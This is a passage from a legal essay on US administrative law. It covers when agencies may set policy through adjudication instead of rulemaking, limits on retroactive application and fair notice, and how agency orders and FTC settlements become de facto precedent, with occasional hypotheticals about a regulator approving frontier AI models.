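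An AI regulator could create the same difficulty by accepting a first safety case on the evidence developers had expected to need, while announcing that all later applicants must also supply outside testing. The first developer would have nothing to appeal because its safety case was approved. Later developers would have reason to contest the requirement, but by then the regulator's staff might regard the question as closed, as the regional office did with Wyman-Gordon. Their stake in the result would help them only if someone at the agency were still willing to consider their objections.

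### What a divided decision settles

Seven justices agreed that the Board may require voter lists and may use a subpoena to get them. On the larger question of procedure, four of the seven condemned *Excelsior* and three disagreed. The Court did not need to settle that question to decide the case, since both groups would have enforced the order. The two dissenters also condemned *Excelsior*, but lawyers usually look for a court's holding only in the opinions that support the result. In *Brown-Forman*, the Sixth Circuit counted the dissents and treated the condemnation as the view of a majority. A lower court is probably not strictly bound by that view, but an agency would be rash to ignore it, since six justices held it.

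The decision does not require agencies to make all general policy through rulemaking. Fortas's group and Black's both accepted that an agency may announce a new policy in a case and apply it there, and Young conceded that the Board could possibly have ordered Wyman-Gordon to supply a list without *Excelsior*. Leahy therefore thinks the case restricted agencies only slightly. The decision does make it risky for an agency to announce a standard that binds everyone except the parties to the case.

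An agency would also be unwise to rely on the idea that a later order cures a badly made standard, since five justices rejected that view. If it wants to reuse such a standard, it would do better to defend it again in the later case and answer the objections of the party it is about to bind.

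## Bell Aerospace: new principles, reliance and fair notice

In July 1970 a branch of the United Automobile Workers asked the Labor Board to hold an election among 25 buyers at Bell Aerospace's plant in Wheatfield, New York. The buyers chose suppliers, negotiated prices and wrote purchase orders. The company replied that they were "managerial employees", who had no right under the National Labor Relations Act to bargain through a union. The Board had treated buyers as managers since the 1940s, and in 1950 it had said that buyers could not have bargaining rights at all. In May 1971 it ordered the election anyway. The Supreme Court had to decide whether an agency must make a rule to abandon its own precedent. The new policy would apply to the company in the case, unlike the one in *Excelsior*.

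### The appeals court demands a rule

Each buyer could place orders below $5,000 on his own signature, and one committed more than $1.3 million of the company's credit in 19 months without anyone's approval. But larger orders needed a superior's consent. On the Minuteman missile project, which brought in about 70% of the company's sales, a team chaired by a buyer made the main decisions.

The Board held that the Act covered even managers, unless joining a union would create a conflict of interest in labor relations, so it did not think it had to decide whether the buyers were managers. The company warned that unionised buyers would favour unionised suppliers, or would have parts made in the plant to create work for other union members. The Board dismissed this as conjecture. The buyers voted 15 to 9 for the union. The company could not yet challenge the election ruling in court, so it refused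 to bargain, and the Board found the refusal unlawful.

In *Bell Aerospace Company Division of Textron Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, Chief Judge Henry Friendly (1973) of the Second Circuit held that Congress had meant to exclude all true managers. The Board could still find that these buyers were not true managers, and had enough evidence to do so. But the court could not tell whether the Board had relied on that ground, and under *Chenery I* this was reason enough to send the case back.

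Friendly then held that the Board could change its position on buyers only by issuing a rule. Hundreds of thousands of buyers worked across the country, and he thought the new policy was in substance meant for all of them. Unlike in *Excelsior*, the Board had not even invited outside comment. He also saw no urgency. In an unfair labor practice case against an employer, the parties have already acted and the Board has to rule one way or the other, but nothing prevented it from writing a rule about which employees may form a union. He conceded that the change exposed employers to no unexpected liability, but he worried about the quality of the decision. He thought an agency that has held a position for so long should make particularly sure that it has all the available information before dropping it.

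### The Supreme Court's reasons

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974), the Supreme Court agreed with Friendly, by five votes to four, that the Act excludes all managers, so the Board had to look at the buyers again under the correct standard. But all nine justices rejected his view that the Board needed to make a rule. The four dissenters accepted that part of the decision in an opinion by Justice Byron White. The nine justices included Douglas, who had complained in *Wyman-Gordon* that the Board liked to play "fast and loose" with the rules on rulemaking.

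Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the Board may announce "new principles" while deciding a case, and that it is initially up to the Board whether to make policy by rule or by order. He cited *Chenery II* and *Wyman-Gordon*, quoting remarks from the latter about how decided cases shape policy but leaving out the plurality's condemnation of *Excelsior*. The omission is defensible because any Board decision about buyers would bind Bell Aerospace itself.

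Powell then used Friendly's strongest fact, the large number of buyers, to support adjudication. Their duties varied widely between companies and industries, so he doubted that any general standard would be of more than marginal use. The Board therefore had reason to develop its standards cautiously, case by case, with attention to what the buyers in each company actually did. Powell gave "great weight" to the Board's judgment that adjudication suited this purpose best.

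Whether Friendly or Powell was right depends on what the Board planned to do. If it planned to announce that buyers as a class are not managers, Friendly had the better argument, because other employers would lose based on a hearing about the Wheatfield plant alone. A rule would have added little if the Board planned to examine the authority of each company's buyers, as Powell assumed it would. Powell was also rather generous in treating the Board's preference for cases as a judgment about procedure, since Friendly had attributed it to a "congenital disinclination" to make rules.

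The U.S. Supreme Court decided a narrower question in *Bell Aerospace* than the decision's reputation suggests. The Board's boldest step had been to declare that the Act covers nearly all managers. The Court held that this was wrong, and expressly declined to say whether it would have needed a rule. It decided only that the Board would not need a rule if, on reconsideration, it found that these particular buyers were not managers. The decision's scope became an issue again in *Brown-Forman*.

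In reply to Friendly's point about information, Powell accepted that a rulemaking would let the Board hear from industry and labor before changing course. But he thought the Board could reasonably decide that a hearing would produce enough information, since the buyers and the company would both have a full opportunity to speak. That is a fair answer if the outcome depends on one company's facts, but a weak one if the decision will settle matters for companies the Board has not consulted.

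### The exceptions

Powell allowed that relying on adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion or a violation of the Act, but he gave no examples and found neither in this case. Nobody had shown that employers had relied on the old decisions so heavily that the Board should not be free to reconsider them through adjudication. The Board was not imposing new liability for past actions taken in good-faith reliance on its pronouncements, and the case did not involve fines or damages. Since the Board had not yet reached a final decision about the buyers, any worry about the consequences was largely speculative.

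Powell did not turn these considerations into a test. He left open how much reliance would be too much and whether a fine alone would rule out making policy through a case. He also treated two different problems as one. Heavy reliance might mean that an agency should not change its policy through a case at all. A fine for past conduct is a smaller problem, because a court can leave the new policy in place and refuse only to apply it to earlier conduct. The D.C. Circuit had done this two years before, in a dispute about strikers at a bottling plant, and courts still use the factors it listed.

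### Five factors and a strike in Dallas

Workers at the Coca-Cola plant in Dallas went on strike in July 1966 after negotiations broke down, and the company hired replacements. When the strike ended on 4 November, the union asked the company to take everyone back. The company reinstated only ten strikers that month and said that the others had lost their jobs permanently. By late February normal turnover had produced 242 vacancies, which the company filled through newspaper advertisements and employment agencies. It did not seek out the former strikers, though it told the union that any who came to the plant would get "due consideration", and there was no evidence that it turned any of them away.

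In 1966 and 1967, the Coca-Cola plant had no duty to offer vacancies to former strikers first. Under the Board's settled policy, a striker whose job had gone to a permanent replacement was just another applicant. In December 1967 the Supreme Court cast doubt on that policy in *Fleetwood Trailer*, a case about jobs that opened up when a business expanded. In June 1968 the Board abandoned the policy in *Laidlaw* and required employers to offer vacancies to former strikers first. In 1970 the Board applied *Laidlaw* to the plant's earlier conduct, ordering the company to reinstate the strikers with back pay and to dismiss later hires if necessary.

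Judge Carl McGowan (1972), in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board*, had no quarrel with the *Laidlaw* policy, and neither did the company. The dispute was about applying it to the past. He began from the balance in *Chenery II* between the harm of retroactivity and the harm of defeating the statute, and identified five considerations that bear on it:

1. whether the case is one of first impression;
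2. whether the new standard departs abruptly from established practice or fills a gap in unsettled law;
3. how far the party relied on the old standard;
4. how heavy a burden the retroactive order imposes;
5. how strong an interest the statute gives the agency in applying the new standard despite that reliance.

The first is the least intuitive. Someone who persuades an agency to change its policy should normally benefit from the change, because otherwise people would have less reason to challenge outdated doctrine. That argument supported applying the new policy in *Laidlaw* itself, but it gave little support for applying the policy to Coca-Cola, whose later case concerned conduct that predated *Laidlaw*.

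The next two factors also favoured the company. The old standard was explicit and courts had upheld it, so the Board was not filling a gap. The company had followed its lawyers' advice throughout. Its personnel manager testified that he had not contacted former strikers about vacancies because he did not think the law required it, and the official who heard the evidence believed him. Soon after *Laidlaw*, the company sent an offer to every striker. The burden was the back pay the Board wanted for a period when the company had been doing what the Board allowed.

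The Board relied only on the fifth factor, arguing that back pay was necessary to protect the right to strike. McGowan answered that a statute's purpose does not by itself show that a particular remedy is needed. The employer in *Laidlaw* had been openly hostile, warning workers that if they struck and were replaced they would "lose forever" their right to re-employment. An offer of reinstatement alone might not repair such intimidation, but McGowan found no similar hostility in Dallas.

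The court refused to enforce reinstatement or back pay for any period before *Fleetwood*. It let the Board consider remedies for vacancies after 15 January 1968, which gave the company four weeks to notice that the law was changing. Friendly had also used *Fleetwood* as the dividing line a little earlier, when he upheld back pay against another employer under *Laidlaw*. The events in that case came after *Fleetwood*, so the new policy was hardly a surprise.

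The decision's standard of review and remedy matter beyond labor law. McGowan treated the balance as a question of law on which judges owe the agency no particular deference. Courts therefore give great weight to an agency's choice to proceed by case, but much less to its decision to apply the resulting standard to the past. The remedy was modest, since the court left *Laidlaw* in place and only excused the company from paying for the period before it could have foreseen the change. The Second Circuit adopted the five factors in 1980, and a case index published by Syfert lists a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that used them.

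### Losing the chance to apply

The Dallas case concerned money for past conduct. In 2015 the Tenth Circuit found that refusing someone a permission can also be retroactive, although a refusal usually looks less harsh.

Alfonzo De Niz Robles had entered the United States illegally more than once. One provision of immigration law let the Attorney General grant lawful residence to people who had entered illegally. A later provision appeared to bar repeat entrants until they had spent ten years abroad. In 2005 the Tenth Circuit held that the first provision prevailed. De Niz Robles relied on that ruling in 2007 and applied for residence instead of leaving. Later that year the Board of Immigration Appeals, an agency tribunal, reached the opposite conclusion in someone else's case. The Tenth Circuit eventually deferred to the tribunal, which then used its 2007 decision to reject De Niz Robles's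 application without considering whether he deserved residence.

The government argued that this was not retroactive. Neil Gorsuch (2015), then an appeals court judge, disagreed in *De Niz Robles v. Lynch*. In 2007 the applicant had two lawful routes to residence, and he chose one because a court had told him it was open. If he had known otherwise, he could have left the country at once, and by 2015 he would have been two years from eligibility. Instead he had lost eight years and still had ten to wait. He was entitled only to have the Attorney General consider his application, not to a favourable answer, but Gorsuch held that losing that chance was a real burden. The government would suffer hardly any harm, because it could still consider the application and refuse it.

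Gorsuch also proposed a more general principle. Courts normally apply their decisions to past events, while legislation normally governs only the future. So the more an agency acts like a legislator writing a new standard for everybody, rather than a judge applying existing standards to particular facts, the stronger the case for applying its decision only to later conduct. Otherwise an agency could avoid the limits on retroactive rules by announcing its policy in a case.

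The principle is attractive partly because the factors are so hard to weigh. Gorsuch compared weighing them to measuring the weight of a stone against the length of a line, and said he could be confident only because every factor favored the same result. Reliance was the most important factor. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against an immigrant in a similar position because he applied before any court had endorsed his route, so he could not have relied on such a ruling.

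Part of the opinion now has a weaker foundation, because Gorsuch was addressing an agency that had used its power to fill gaps in an ambiguous statute to override a court, under a doctrine of deference that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Loper Bright*. That exact situation should not recur. But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion to set a standard, and an agency that uses such discretion in a case acts much like a legislator. Gorsuch also reached the same result under a version of the five factors, and that reasoning never depended on the old doctrine.

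### Fair notice

The Constitution adds a firmer limit when the government punishes someone. The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires laws to give people fair notice of what they require. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the broadcasting regulator had condemned broadcasts under a new standard it adopted after they aired.

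The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts. In 2001 guidance, it told stations that a brief or passing reference tended to weigh against a finding of indecency. Over the next two years, Fox broadcast two awards shows in which a celebrity swore unexpectedly, and ABC showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a police drama. In 2004, in a case about a third awards show, the FCC said that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new approach to the earlier broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, more than $1.2 million in all.

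The Court threw out both findings. The government cited a 1960 FCC decision suggesting that televised nudity might be unlawful, but one isolated remark was not enough notice for a penalty of that size, especially as the FCC had since excused brief nudity. Fox also won, even though the FCC had not fined it and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it when renewing licences. This was because the statute let the FCC consider a history of offences when setting later penalties, and the finding could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. An agency therefore cannot avoid the duty of fair notice just by declining to impose a fine.

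The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2009 that the FCC's change of policy was not arbitrary, and in 2012 it left the agency free to keep or revise the policy for later broadcasts.

Three days before the *Fox* ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp* (2012), which involved a different kind of surprise. Two former sales representatives, whose job was to persuade doctors to prescribe the company's drugs, sued for unpaid overtime. Employers do not owe overtime to an "outside salesman", and drug companies had assumed for decades that this exemption covered their representatives, who numbered about 90,000. The Department of Labor had never taken action against the companies for not paying overtime. In 2009 it began filing briefs in private lawsuits, arguing that the representatives were not outside salesmen.

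Courts at that time usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, refused to defer because doing so would have imposed potentially massive liability for conduct that occurred long before the Department announced its view. He wrote that people can be expected to follow an interpretation once an agency announces it, but not to "divine the agency's interpretations in advance". He cited *Bell Aerospace* as suggesting that agencies should not change an interpretation in a case if this would create new liability for past acts done in good-faith reliance, or would involve fines or damages. Powell had mentioned these factors only to say that they were absent, but by 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court was treating them as reasons for an agency not to change its interpretation in a case.

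*Christopher* broadened the idea of reliance, because the industry had relied more on the Department's long silence than on its statements. But it gave weaker protection than *Fox*, because the Court only refused to defer to the Department's interpretation and did not hold that liability would be unconstitutional. The Court then read the regulations for itself and concluded that the representatives were salesmen. If the regulations had clearly excluded them from that category, the industry might have lost despite its surprise.

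### Why refusing permission is different

Suppose a regulator decides that frontier models need testing by outside specialists. It could fine a developer for releasing a model last year without such tests, or it could refuse to approve the developer's next model until the tests are done. The standard is the same in both cases, but a court would probably be much more suspicious of the fine.

The developer can usually do the missing work on its next model and apply again, but it cannot go back and run pre-release tests on last year's model. In an opinion that McGowan quoted, Friendly wrote that judges' hackles rise when an agency calls conduct unfair that it had called fair when the party acted, and that they "bristle still more when a financial penalty" follows.

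McGowan's fifth factor also usually weighs more heavily in favour of refusing approval than of imposing a fine. An agency that gives up a penalty can still protect people by enforcing its standard from now on, but if it has to approve something it considers unsafe only because it announced the standard too late, it exposes them to future harm.

Friendly thought adjudication was hardest to avoid when the parties had already acted, but a new standard does the most harm in those cases. He wanted agencies to make a rule for decisions about the future, where a new standard generally does the least harm. Although he did not intend it, his distinction suggests that an agency is best placed to set a new standard through adjudication when it decides an application for approval, because it has to give an answer and that answer mainly concerns the future.

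The line between the two is not always clear, as Chenery's case showed. A developer could be in De Niz Robles's position if a regulator demanded training records that nobody had been told to keep and the developer might have to retrain the model to produce them. To argue this effectively in court, the developer would need to show that it had relied on something official, such as published guidance that called only for tests of the finished model. The first applicant under a new statute would have no earlier approvals to cite, and its expectation that the regulator would be lenient would count for very little.

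## How one decision comes to govern later ones

An agency's order formally binds only the parties to the case, so other companies do not break the law just by ignoring it. When the SEC stopped the managers in Chenery from profiting from their shares, it gave no instructions to managers elsewhere. In practice, few companies ignore an order that concerns their business. Courts expect agencies to be consistent, so an order shows what the agency will probably do next. Officials and lawyers also find it easier to reuse an approach that has already worked than to start again.

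### The duty to be consistent

Section 706 of the APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an agency can fail that test by treating two similar cases differently without explaining why. Suppose a regulator licenses a pesticide based on two field trials, then refuses a rival's product because two trials are too few. The rival can show the court the first order and ask why the agency treated its product differently. The agency may have a good reason, perhaps that the second product stays in the soil longer, but it will probably lose if it didn't give that reason in its decision.

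The first order therefore restricts the agency more than it restricts the rival. If a regulator accepts weak evidence once, it can expect every later applicant to cite that decision.

An agency may still change its policy. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the first of the two Supreme Court rulings on the FCC's stricter policy towards swearing. The FCC's order against Fox still counted it in a broadcaster's favour if the swearing was not repeated, but this did not guarantee protection, according to *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE. A federal appeals court threw out the order because it found the FCC's reasoning inadequate.

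The Supreme Court reversed that decision. An agency must ordinarily "display awareness that it is changing position" and have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not convince a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It may have to explain more if it based the old policy on different factual findings or if people relied on that policy.

An agency can easily meet this test if it knows it is changing course, but not if it hasn't noticed the change. The test also makes precedent easier to follow than to abandon, because an official who follows an earlier order only has to cite it, while one who departs from it has to write a justification, get superiors to agree and perhaps defend it in court. A precedent may therefore last for years even if the agency could lawfully drop it in a few paragraphs.

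An agency must also apply the standard it has announced. In *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. National Labor Relations Board* (1998), managers had bought a truck dealership from their employer, and a union represented its service and parts workers. Labor Board policy let an employer poll its workers about a union only if the employer had a "good faith reasonable doubt" that most of them still supported the union. After several workers told the new owners that support was weak, the owners held a poll, which the union lost by 19 votes to 13. The Board still ruled that the owners had lacked a reasonable doubt and should not have polled the workers.

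The Court accepted the standard as rational but found that the evidence did not support the Board's conclusion. Justice Antonin Scalia also said that an agency could not save such an order by showing that it had always demanded stronger proof than its stated standard implied. The Board could openly adopt a stricter standard, but if it announced one standard and applied another, its hearing officers would not know which to follow and courts could not properly check the result. A regulator that sets too loose a standard in its first decision therefore can't quietly fix it by judging later applications more strictly.

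### Publishing precedents

A company needs to see an agency's earlier decisions before it can hold the agency to them. Section 552(a)(2), part of the Freedom of Information Act, requires agencies to make their final opinions and orders available to the public. According to a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter* (2011), the duty also covers policy statements, staff manuals and indexes to these materials.

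The *Freedom of Information Act* also limits the use of unpublished orders. An agency may cite an order as precedent against a private party only if it has indexed the order and made it available, or if the party has actual and timely notice of its terms. An applicant could therefore object if a regulator refused its application because of an unpublished decision the applicant did not know about. The regulator might still reach the same result, but it would have to justify that result without citing the earlier decision.

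Publication is a weaker protection than notice and comment, because outsiders see the decision only after the agency has made it. The Act also exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from disclosure, so the public version of an approval may leave out the evidence that persuaded the agency. A later applicant might learn which tests were enough but not how good the results had to be.

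### The FTC's data security settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has built detailed standards almost entirely from individual cases. Section 5 of its statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Judge Gerald Tjoflat explained in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) that Congress thought it impossible to list every unfair practice and left the FTC to identify them through litigation. The FTC can also make rules under Section 5, but Congress added so many steps, including hearings with cross-examination, that by 2010 the agency had not attempted one in 32 years. Lawyers quoted in Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) gave that figure.

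From the late 1990s the FTC brought cases against companies that mishandled personal data, and nearly all of them settled. Solove and Hartzog counted more than 170 privacy complaints, only one of which had led to a judicial opinion.

A settlement begins with an investigation, which is usually secret. If the FTC's staff conclude that a company has broken the law, they draft a complaint and a proposed order. The company can sign without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC then normally takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final. Most companies paid nothing at this stage. But in 2014 each later violation of an order could cost up to $16,000, and more than half of the orders that Solove and Hartzog examined lasted 20 years.

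Legally, such an order works like a contract between the FTC and one company, but Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements function as a kind of common law, the law that judges build up decision by decision. Toby Levin, a senior FTC attorney until 2005, told them that internal memos proposing a new case would typically cite earlier complaints and settlements as precedent. Staff also used earlier complaints and settlements as guides when drafting new ones, and Facebook's order repeated the wording of Google's.

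Lawyers outside the agency studied the settlements just as closely. Joel Winston, who moved from the FTC to private practice, was surprised to find lawyers there analysing "literally every word" for hidden messages. The FTC wanted this attention because it had the resources to pursue only a small fraction of offenders. If a settlement attracted too little notice, Levin said, the FTC might bring more cases or send warning letters to other companies.

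The standards became more detailed as the cases accumulated. At first the FTC mostly accused companies of breaking their own privacy promises. In later complaints it criticised particular practices, such as storing data unencrypted, keeping it longer than necessary or failing to fix known weaknesses. By 2014 a careful lawyer could compile a fairly specific list of what to avoid, although the FTC had never adopted such a list as a rule for companies in general.

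### Standards that nobody tests

Companies settle with the FTC for many reasons unrelated to whether the FTC is right. Litigation is expensive and brings bad publicity, while a settlement usually costs nothing up front. A company may settle even if it would have won in court, so the terms show only what that company was willing to accept.

Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that terms acceptable to one company may not suit others of a different size or structure. But they see an advantage in compromise, because at least one business has agreed the terms are workable. They compare the comment period to amicus briefs in court. The comparison is partly fair, but commenters cannot appeal, and the company has agreed not to.

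Some of the criticism came from inside the agency. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, argued that the common law method had failed and that the agency should issue formal guidelines. They were writing about unfair competition, where the FTC had used the same method.

The FTC pursued more than 50 companies over data security, and only two refused to settle, according to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies*. One was the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers had broken into its systems three times between April 2008 and January 2010, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *FTC and Wyndham Settle Data Security Allegations*. The FTC sued, alleging faults such as missing firewalls and unencrypted data. Wyndham replied that the FTC had not given it fair notice of the specific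 security measures it needed.

The Third Circuit (2015) rejected that defence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.*, largely because of Wyndham's other arguments. If a court is going to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, a company can demand to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the judges' count, that no FTC rule or decision deserved deference, and its lawyer had added that settlements did not count. On that basis, the judges interpreted the statute themselves, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, which was an easier standard for the FTC to meet. They thought the statutory test, which weighs harm to consumers against benefits, was clear enough to meet it.

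Commentators drew different lessons about the settlements. Solove's blog, TeachPrivacy, stressed that the court had counted published FTC complaints towards fair notice even though no judge had ruled on them. A commentary on the legal news site JD Supra stressed a footnote in which the judges agreed that the consent orders "were of little use" for understanding what the statute required. Both readings are right, because a complaint warns other companies by describing conduct that the FTC considers unlawful, while an order sets out what one company must do in future, and a company that copies it may be doing more than the law requires.

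Wyndham settled with the FTC in December 2015. *FTC Tips Data Security Hand In Wyndham Pact* (Grande, 2015) reported that lawyers were soon reading the terms for clues about what the FTC expected of other companies.

The other company was LabMD, a small laboratory that tested for cancer. File-sharing software installed on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. A data security firm found the file and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the firm later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that substantial harm was likely. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

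The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything specific. Judge Tjoflat, who wrote the opinion, assumed for the sake of argument that the company's poor security was unfair. Each day of violating the order could bring a penalty of up to $41,484. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a business-friendly legal group, quoted Tjoflat's complaint that LabMD had to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

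For years, the FTC had included similar demands for comprehensive programmes in its settlements. When a company finally challenged such a demand in an appeals court, the judges found it unenforceable, though they did not reject the FTC's view of which security practices were bad. The case supports the critics' argument that long use is poor evidence that a standard is lawful if everyone subject to it has agreed not to challenge it.

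### What an outsider can still argue

Tjoflat also wrote that once the FTC proves in litigation that a practice is unfair, the finding in effect becomes an addition to the statute, much like a rule. But he noted in a footnote that although the FTC can seek penalties from a company outside the earlier case that knowingly does the same thing, that company may dispute both the earlier facts and the conclusion that they amounted to unfairness. The statute does not let the FTC base such penalties on settlements.

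The same distinction matters for other agencies. If a valid rule requires outside testing, an applicant without it will normally lose, even if the applicant thinks the requirement is foolish. It can ask the agency to amend the rule or grant an exception, but until the agency does so, it can simply apply the rule. If the requirement comes only from an earlier order, the applicant can argue in its own case that the standard is wrong or that its product is different, and the agency has to answer those arguments.

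This right is most useful to a company that can stay in business through the delay. LabMD won almost five years after the FTC's complaint, and by then it had stopped operating. A company that needs approval before it can sell its product has even more reason to avoid a dispute. Copying the last successful application is usually quicker than challenging the standard behind it. If every applicant does so, the regulator's staff will see the same kind of evidence each time and may come to treat it as the minimum.

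## When courts find a rule disguised as an order

An order that every later applicant copies looks a lot like a rule. A court may decide that it is a disguised rule, which the agency should have adopted through notice and comment. Deacon notes that courts seldom do so. Before 2026, the best-known examples came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which set aside two orders in the early 1980s and then largely retreated from that approach.

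### A motel owner and a car dealer

Khapabhai Patel came to the United States from India as a student and stayed after his permission ran out. He could apply for permanent residence if he qualified as an investor. A 1973 regulation required investors to put at least $10,000 into a business and have a year's experience or training in that kind of work. Patel had invested $13,500 in a motel and had worked in an Indian guest house for more than a year. The Board of Immigration Appeals still turned him down because it thought an investment also had to create jobs.

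The immigration service had proposed a similar requirement in 1972 and dropped it after public comment. In January 1974 the appeals board decided *Heitland* under the regulation that applied before 1973. The board remarked in passing that the new regulation also required job creation, and it later used that remark against Patel.

In *Patel v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1981), the Ninth Circuit compared the appeals board's remark to *Excelsior*, in which the Labor Board had announced a requirement without applying it to the parties. The appeals board had applied its job requirement to Heitland only under the old regulation. For applicants under the new one, it had announced a general requirement for the future. The judges held that the government needed a rulemaking to add that requirement. They also thought it unfair to apply it to Patel, who faced deportation after the agency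 had sent applicants confusing signals.

Deacon thinks the court could have decided *Patel* more simply. A valid regulation binds the agency until the agency amends it through rulemaking, and the appeals board had refused a man who met every condition in the regulation. On that reasoning, *Patel* would be irrelevant where an agency has no regulation on the subject.

The FTC had no such regulation when it brought a case against Francis Ford, an Oregon car dealership. When a customer stopped paying, the dealership repossessed the car and credited the customer with its wholesale value. It charged the customer for overhead and lost profits as well as repair costs, then sold the car at the retail price and kept the surplus. Other dealers commonly did the same. The FTC also brought cases against the three big car makers, but everyone except Francis Ford settled. The national dealers' association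 asked to take part but got no hearing. The FTC then ordered Francis Ford to credit customers with the best possible price and to stop charging them for overhead and lost profits.

In *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out that order because it found that the order changed existing law and would apply widely. The FTC had based the order on a provision of commercial law that 49 states had enacted almost word for word. The agency had also attached a summary of its decision, apparently to inform other dealers, and was still considering a public rule on closely related credit practices.

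The first two facts could describe almost any important precedent. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the panel's reasoning conflicted with *Bell Aerospace* and with a 1979 decision by the same circuit. He suspected that his colleagues had declined a rehearing because they read the ruling as only stopping an agency from adopting by order a standard that it was still considering in a rulemaking.

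The Ninth Circuit adopted much the same reading in *Cities of Anaheim, Riverside, Banning, Colton and Azusa, Cal. v. F.E.R.C* (1984), with Reinhardt on the panel. Five cities that bought electricity wholesale wanted the federal energy regulator to delay their supplier's price increase for five months. The regulator delayed it for one day. Over several cases, it had developed a policy of brief delays when no more than a tenth of an increase looked excessive. The cities quoted *Ford Motor* and argued that any general change in the law needed a rule.

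The court disagreed, treating *Patel* as a case about using an order to amend a recent rule and *Ford Motor* as one about using an order to replace a pending rulemaking. Agencies also had to avoid sudden changes that caused undue hardship to people who had relied on the old policy. But the cities had not relied on it, and they could get refunds if the new prices proved excessive.

This narrower form of the doctrine is sensible. It stops an agency from seeking public comment on a proposal and then adopting it in a case while the proceeding is still open or after dropping the proposal. Deacon would narrow the doctrine further, arguing that courts should ask only whether an order violates a regulation already in force.

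Another early ruling, *First Bancorporation* (1984), took a different approach. The Federal Reserve had decided that banks could not offer a certain kind of account without regulation, because such accounts would undermine the purposes of the statute. The Tenth Circuit set the order aside, partly because the Federal Reserve had not examined any specific facts about the harm this bank's accounts might do. Deacon replies that examining the bank more closely would achieve nothing if its customers resembled those of other banks. That is true, but the Federal Reserve would have had to examine the bank's customers to know whether they did.

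### New Jersey's six factors

New Jersey is much readier to find a disguised rule under its own state procedure act. In *Metromedia, Inc. v. Director, Division of Taxation* (1984), the state had taxed a broadcaster whose New York television station reached New Jersey viewers. Officials worked out the tax partly from the station's share of the audience in New Jersey, a method they had never put in a rule. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that they needed one. An agency's decision counts as a rule there if it has all or most of these features:

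1. it covers a large part of the public or of an industry, rather than a narrow group;
2. the agency intends to apply it uniformly to everyone in a similar position;
3. it operates only in future cases;
4. it sets a standard that the statute does not state or clearly imply;
5. it expresses a new policy, or a significant change from a clear earlier one;
6. it interprets the law or decides general policy.

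*Excelsior* has all six features. But many federal precedents that nobody questions have at least four, because any new reading of a vague statute will have most of the six if it affects a whole industry. New Jersey's courts can use the test to push state agencies towards rules, but federal courts have less freedom to do so after *Bell Aerospace*.

### Two standards for ordering an employer to bargain

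*Brown-Forman* arose from a long argument about what should happen when an employer breaks the law to defeat a union. Workers can show support for a union in a secret ballot or by signing cards. If most sign cards but the union then loses an election, the Labor Board can sometimes order the employer to bargain anyway.

For more than fifty years, the Board decided when to issue a bargaining order under *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969). In that case, the Supreme Court held that outrageous and pervasive violations can justify an order and that minor ones cannot. In cases between the two, the Board can order bargaining only if it finds that there is only a slight chance of holding a fair second election and that the cards are a better guide to what workers want.

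In 2023 the Board replaced the *Gissel* standard in a case against Cemex, a building materials company that had committed more than twenty violations, including threats to dismiss workers who organised. The Board first applied *Gissel*, found that the company would probably break the law again before a second election, and ordered it to bargain. It then announced that in future, if an employer's violations were serious enough to make the Board set aside an election, it would order bargaining without asking whether a second election could be fair. It applied this standard to Cemex too, but acknowledged that doing so added nothing to the company's obligations.

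The change could easily have mattered at Brown-Forman's distillery. Workers there had received a raise of $1 an hour and thought it too small. After managers heard that the union might have cards from 50% to 60% of the workforce, the company announced a $4 raise. It had never before given these workers two general raises in one year. It also extended merit raises to new and recently promoted staff and gave workers more choice over their December holidays. One worker who had supported the union asked for his card back, and another said he was taking "the bribe". The union lost the election 45 to 14, and an administrative law judge recommended a bargaining order under both standards. The Board relied only on *Cemex*, so it never decided whether a second election could be fair.

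### The majority's two tests

Judge David McKeague wrote for himself and Judge Richard Griffin. They doubted whether the *Cemex* standard was consistent with the traditional preference for elections, but left that question open. The Sixth Circuit instead asked two questions about how the Board had made the standard:

- Did the Board derive it from the facts of the *Cemex* case?
- Did the Board create it in order to resolve the dispute between the parties?

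The majority answered no to both. On the facts, the Board had written that "decades of experience" with *Gissel* persuaded it that the old standard did not work, but that experience came from other cases. The majority's most effective point is that the Board could hardly have learned from Cemex's conduct that *Gissel* was inadequate, because eleven pages earlier the Board had said that a *Gissel* order would protect the workers' choice and deter misconduct.

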